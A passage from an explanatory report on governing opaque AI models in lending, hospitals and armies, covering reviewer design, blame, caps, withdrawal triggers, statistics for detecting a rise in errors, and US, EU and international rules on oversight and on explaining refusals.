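**Judging before seeing the advice.** A reviewer who records her own answer first can't simply adopt the model's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the model's agreed with it less, whether or not it was right, and didn't take longer. The method therefore reduces automation bias but increases aversion, so it suits tasks that people do well on their own. It also records for the institution what the person would have decided without the model,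 and it keeps her in practice. A bank that can't afford this for every loan could require it for the largest loans and a random tenth of the rest.

**Planting known errors.** Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank could similarly slip 50 wrong recommendations into a reviewer's queue. If she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between 45% and 75%, a range narrow enough for the bank to tell whether she is reading the files. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, and the software must remove them before anyone acts on them. A planted strike recommendation that wasn't removed could kill someone, so armies should use this test only in exercises.

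Planting errors also makes mistakes more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert. Reviewers who expect more mistakes in the test weeks will perform better then, so the bank should plant a few errors all year.

Software can enforce a minimum review time, for example by blocking approval until two minutes have passed. This prevents 20-second reviews, but it can't make anyone read the case. The minimum is more useful for calculating how many recommendations an institution can handle. At two minutes each, six reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases can review 1,080 recommendations a day. If the model produces 3,000, the institution must hire more reviewers, let some recommendations through without a real review, or have the model produce fewer. Without a minimum, reviewers deal with the extra cases by speeding up.

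A supplier's accuracy figure describes the model alone, but patients and customers are affected by the decisions that staff make with it. An institution should therefore compare the errors made on similar cases by the person alone, the model alone and both together. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person and model together are right 92% of the time, showing the difference reliably takes about 3,200 cases in each group. A small hospital won't have that many, so it can pool results with others or look only at the cases where the person and the model disagree, because all the difference comes from those.

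A hospital can also schedule some sessions without the model, to check whether its doctors' own results are slipping and to give them practice. Patients in those sessions would lose the model's help, so where it clearly finds more disease, the doctors can practise on past cases instead.

### Who answers for an error the reviewer accepted

When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, her signature is on the file, so a complaint or an inquiry usually starts with her. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the reviewer absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

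A fair rule is to hold the reviewer responsible for errors she could have caught with the information, training and time she had. If a loan file shows that the missed payments belong to another customer, an officer who had ten minutes to read it is responsible for not noticing, but if her manager allowed her only 20 seconds, the manager is responsible. A supplier that knew its network missed tumours in dense tissue and didn't disclose it is responsible for those misses, and a hospital that bought the network without testing it on its own patients shares the blame. The institution still has a duty to put things right for the patient or customer, whoever made the mistake.

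In an army, the officer who approves a strike is still responsible for it, but so are the commanders who set the software's minimum confidence level, the number of civilian deaths to accept and the number of targets an officer must clear in a shift. The commanders' decisions affect every strike, while an officer's care affects only the targets that officer reviews.

The risk of blame also affects whether reviewers overrule a model. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with every alarm, including those she thinks are false. Hospitals and banks that want staff to overrule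 a model need to protect those who record their reasons for doing so and turn out to be wrong.

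## Setting limits, monitoring and withdrawal under current rules

A reviewer who checks cases one at a time will accept some of the model's mistakes, however well the institution designs her job, so the institution also needs controls on the model as a whole. Most of these controls can be used without understanding how the model works.

### Five controls for an opaque model

The entries in this table are invented, but they show how specific each control needs to be.

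| Control | Lender | Hospital renewing prescriptions | Army marking vehicles in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Personal loans up to £15,000, for applicants with two years of records | Listed drugs, at the dose the patient already takes | Daylight images from two types of drone, in one region |
| Cap | 1,000 approvals a month | 90 days' supply per renewal | As many marked vehicles as the analysts on shift can check |
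| Staged authority | Advice first, then small loans without an officer | Review before the pharmacy, then afterwards, then by sample | Exercises first, then surveillance, then strike planning |
| Fallback | A points score | The patient's physician | Analysts reading the images |
| Trigger for withdrawal | 18 errors in the last 440 checked loans | One severe error | Snow, or a failed weekly test |

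A list of permitted uses works only if somebody can tell when the model has gone outside it. "Supports lending decisions" excludes nothing, whereas the table's limits let an ordinary program reject any file outside them before it reaches the network. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, took a similar approach in a framework it published for its examiners in November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a bank may set these boundaries "in terms that can be tested" and may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This is sensible because the bank has no track record outside the limits, and a single good result there gives it little reason to expect another.

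A cap limits the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly, and in about 45 minutes it sent millions of unintended orders that cost it more than $460 million. Knight had no automatic link between its total position and its orders, so nothing stopped them. A cap would work the same way on a neural network, though Knight's software was not one. Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by trying to go back to the old software. Staff need to practise switching to a fallback so that it works when needed.

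With staged authority, the institution lets the model do more as evidence accumulates, as in the Utah pilot. A stage should end after a set number of cases rather than a set period, because six months may bring too few cases to show anything.

An institution should write down what will trigger withdrawal before it starts using the model, because after a bad month the people who chose the model will have reasons to call it bad luck. The same document should name someone who can switch the model off at any hour and cover the decisions the model has already made. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that after a failure a bank may identify every customer affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the harm has been fully remedied. The bank can do that only if it kept a log of the inputs, outputs and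 model version for each decision.

### How long a doubling of errors can go unnoticed

Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and the bank checks 100 cases a month. A common rule, called three-sigma, is to raise the alarm when the measured rate is three standard errors above normal. For *n* cases, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n), so the doubling reaches the alarm when:

3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n) = 0.02

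This gives an *n* of about 440, or more than four months of checks. With that many cases, the bank has only about an even chance of an alarm, because the measured rate falls below the true rate by luck half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs about 850 cases, or eight and a half months of checks.

| Error rate rises from | To | Cases for an even chance of an alarm | Time at 100 checks a month |
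|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 81 | Under a month |
| 2% | 4% | 441 | 4.4 months |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1,791 | 18 months |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,991 | 7.5 years |

If the model decides 10,000 cases a month and the bank checks 100 of them, the model makes about 880 extra errors in the 4.4 months before an alarm in the 2% row. Checking 400 cases a month cuts this to about 220, as does limiting the model to 2,500 cases a month while still checking 100. The cap and the amount of checking are therefore partial substitutes, so a bank that can't afford to check more cases can lower the cap instead.

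The bank can detect a rise in errors sooner by keeping a running total. It adds 0.69 for each wrong case and subtracts 0.02 for each right one, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches 3. (The amounts come from the natural logarithms of 4% ÷ 2% and 96% ÷ 98%.) On average, the alarm comes about 300 cases after the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and about once in 3,000 cases while the rate stays at 2%.

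These figures assume that the bank learns the right answer immediately. If a loan takes a year to go bad, errors that begin in January will not trigger an alarm until about May of the following year. Meanwhile, the bank can monitor the model's inputs, which it knows immediately. During a payment holiday, for example, missed payments stop appearing in new files. If 20% of applicants normally have a missed payment on file, 100 files in a row without any would practically never happen by chance, so the bank could notice within days. But monitoring inputs doesn't detect a change in what they mean, such as when higher interest rates make the same debts harder to repay.

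Average error rates can also hide rare disasters. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework covers monitoring of both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". Ordinary checking would find such events slowly, as the last row of the table shows, so the bank also needs to test the model regularly on cases chosen to provoke severe errors.

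### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces a model with a new version, the old record still applies to cases where both versions give the same answer, and nowhere else. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where the versions disagree

Suppose the old version was wrong in 2% of cases, and the bank runs the new one on 1,000 recent files and the two disagree on 30. The new version's error rate on cases like these is probably no more than about 5 or 6%. Staff can then look up what happened in the 30 files to see which version was right more often, which is much quicker than building a new record.

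By the same calculation, if a hospital has shown that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a new version that disagrees with the old one in 1% of cases could make them in about 1 in 100. The bound holds only for cases like those in the replay. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may phrase the same advice differently each time, so staff first have to decide which differences matter.

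Suppliers don't always announce changes to their models. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that they may alter a model without any change to the bank's contract, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through updates or new instructions. An agent may also behave differently once it gets new tools or prompts, even if its model stays the same. A buyer can ask for a fixed version number, notice of changes and a period in which the old version stays available. It should repeat its tests whenever any setting changes.

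### When many institutions use the same model

Suppose each of 50 banks uses a different model, and each model has a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, independently of the others. On average, one bank's model fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 20 million. If all 50 banks use the same model, the average is still one bank affected a year, but the model fails at all 50 banks at once in about one year out of 50. A single bank couldn't tell the difference from its own record, because its risk is 2% a year either way.

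In July 2024, a routine software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind. A faulty file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals, banks and airlines lost systems on the same day. Bad answers from a neural network would be harder to notice than a crashed computer. Banks that rely on the same network might all sell the same assets or lend to the same bad borrowers before anyone saw a pattern.

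When lenders use the same model, an applicant wrongly refused by one is likely to be refused by the others too. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse about three good applicants in ten million. That share rises to 5% if they all use the same model on the same facts.

Under the US guidance on model risk, banks should consider what their own models have in common, such as shared data or assumptions, but only a regulator can see what the models at several banks have in common. The one advantage of sharing a model is that a failure noticed at one hospital can protect the others, if that hospital reports what went wrong. Fallbacks should differ too, since fifty banks that all switched to the same second supplier would again be exposed to the same failures.

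### US banks after April 2026

For fifteen years, large US banks tested their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

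A bank that validates a model under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still assesses the model's "conceptual soundness", but it doesn't always have to evaluate the theory behind the model. For some models, the regulators accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This matters for neural networks, which aren't built on a theory of borrowers.

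Benchmarking is the sounder of the two alternatives. Selbæk and Hammer found that interpretability measures can reward a misleading explanation. A bank that compares its network with a readable model on the same loans would be doing roughly what Rudin proposed, but the comparison would not reveal mistakes that both models had learned from the same records.

The guidance covers neural networks that score borrowers but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". When a bank refuses a loan, the guidance may therefore cover the network that forecast the default but not the language model that drafted the refusal letter, even though any false reason would appear in the letter. The regulators leave banks to choose controls for these excluded systems through their own risk management.

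The regulators also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. The OCC's 2026 bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management*, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports separate standards under which examiners are to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation.

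An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 didn't fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It expects examiners to still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI. By June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* supported that expectation, reporting from unnamed sources that examiners were asking banks about "kill switches" and contingency plans.

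The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", as federal agencies now do under an executive order. Examiners can sort each use into one of four tiers by seven factors, including reversibility, autonomy and explainability. The consequences of a failure matter more than how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can start payments may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. But Steptoe notes that the framework creates no requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by it. So a bank's strongest reasons to control an opaque model are still the losses it could suffer and the laws that protect its customers.

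### The Financial Stability Board and the Bank of England

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for national regulators, addresses opacity more directly. Its final guidance of 15 October 2026 recommends twelve practices. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, describes one of them as choosing more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or else considering compensating controls. Choosing a more explainable system is usually feasible in lending, because readable models are nearly as accurate as networks. A bank that prefers a network for lending would need to show what its extra controls are.

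The FSB also wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB dropped a line from its June draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans". This matters for controls because a manager can expect an employee, but not an agent, to use common sense to fill the gaps in a loosely worded goal. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB also counts failing to adopt AI as a risk, for example because a bank would be worse at detecting cyberattacks.

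The Bank of England has had its own model-risk principles for large banks since May 2024. Its supervisors and the European Central Bank's are now pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to three people with knowledge of the supervisors' thinking quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A recovery plan is a fallback for the whole bank, whether the failure came from a model, a supplier or an attacker.

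### Medicine: can the clinician review the basis?

Under a 2016 US statute, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, and its maker then needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as patient records, and it must support a professional's decision. The fourth condition is an explicit test of opacity. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

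In its guidance on the fourth condition, the FDA asks makers for a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but in January 2026 it said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

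A language model that recommends a drug and cites the page of a guideline might pass, since the doctor can read the page. A network that turns 200 laboratory values into a warning would have trouble passing, because a doctor can see the values but not how the network weighed them. Software that fails the test isn't banned but is treated as a medical device, so its maker has to satisfy the FDA about its safety and performance. The law in effect accepts either reasons that a doctor can check or evidence that the regulator can check, though the evidence behind a clearance is often much weaker than the evidence from a trial like MASAI.

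The FDA has a procedure for updates that banking lacks. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and an assessment of the risks. For example, the maker of a scan reader could plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided that every new version catches at least 85% of the tumours in a fixed set of cases. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A hospital should still compare the versions on its own patients.

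### Military advice and the rule on weapons

The best-known US rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department last rewrote in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must pass realistic tests and pass them again after changes.

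The directive governs weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a separate program that only recommends targets or plans to a staff. It covers target recognition software inside a missile, but not the same software when it sends a list of targets to an officer, even if the officer approves nearly everything on the list.

The CSET report on military decision support recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context, and change its settings as conditions change. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record flaws and mishaps. An army could adopt all of these recommendations without understanding the software.

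Military policy on commercial language models has shifted towards faster deployment. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts and to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

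A military user therefore can't rely on the supplier's usage rules to limit use and has to write its own. The 30-day target also leaves little time for testing. A month is long enough to run a new model on archived cases and see where it disagrees with the old one, but not to plan and run an exercise against an opponent who adapts.

### The right to be told why

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason.

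For scoring systems, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, as they did for the applicant with heavy debts. Both require each factor to have its own score, which isn't the case in a neural network.

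In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and proposed changes to Regulation B that November. The duty to give reasons remained, because withdrawing guidance doesn't change the act or the regulation, and the proposal concerned discrimination, not refusal notices. The duty still mattered to examiners in November 2026, because a bank's explainability score under the OCC's framework depends partly on whether the bank can trace a model's output to reasons good enough for a refusal notice.

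European law can require more. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

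The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply when a person is involved. In 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Suppliers must give users enough information to interpret the output (Article 13) and design systems for human oversight (Article 14). Users must monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious risk (Article 26). Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety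 laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the high-risk chapter but depends on its classification, so a borrower probably can't use it before December 2027. The act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

### What the lender can truthfully write

The method that the EU court suggested is one that any lender can use on an opaque model, because it requires only running the model again. Take the applicant with debts of one and a half times income and one missed payment, whom the seven-number network gives a 50% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 40%, and it could write:

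> We refused your application because our model estimated your chance of default at 50%, and our limit is 40%. The main reason was your debts, which are 150% of your yearly income. If they had been below about 76% of your income and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan. Your missed payment also raised the estimate, but we would have refused you even without it.

The lender can test every statement in this letter. The network approves the applicant with debts at 40% of income and refuses at 150%, so the lender tries the midpoint, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of whichever half contains the change from approval to refusal. Seven runs locate the switch at 76% to within a percentage point. The same search works on a network with millions of weights. When an application contains many facts, many different changes could reverse the decision, and the lender should report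 ones the applicant could make.

The lender doesn't know enough to write that paying off debt would make this person a safer borrower, because the network learned which people default and not what causes them to. It also doesn't know enough to write that the refusal was right, since half the people with this forecast would be expected to repay.

The 76% figure also applies only to the version of the network that made the decision. If the applicant reduces their debts to 70% of income and reapplies after the supplier has replaced the network, they may still be refused. The lender can keep the old version for six months and honour its decisions, or say in the letter that the figure may change.
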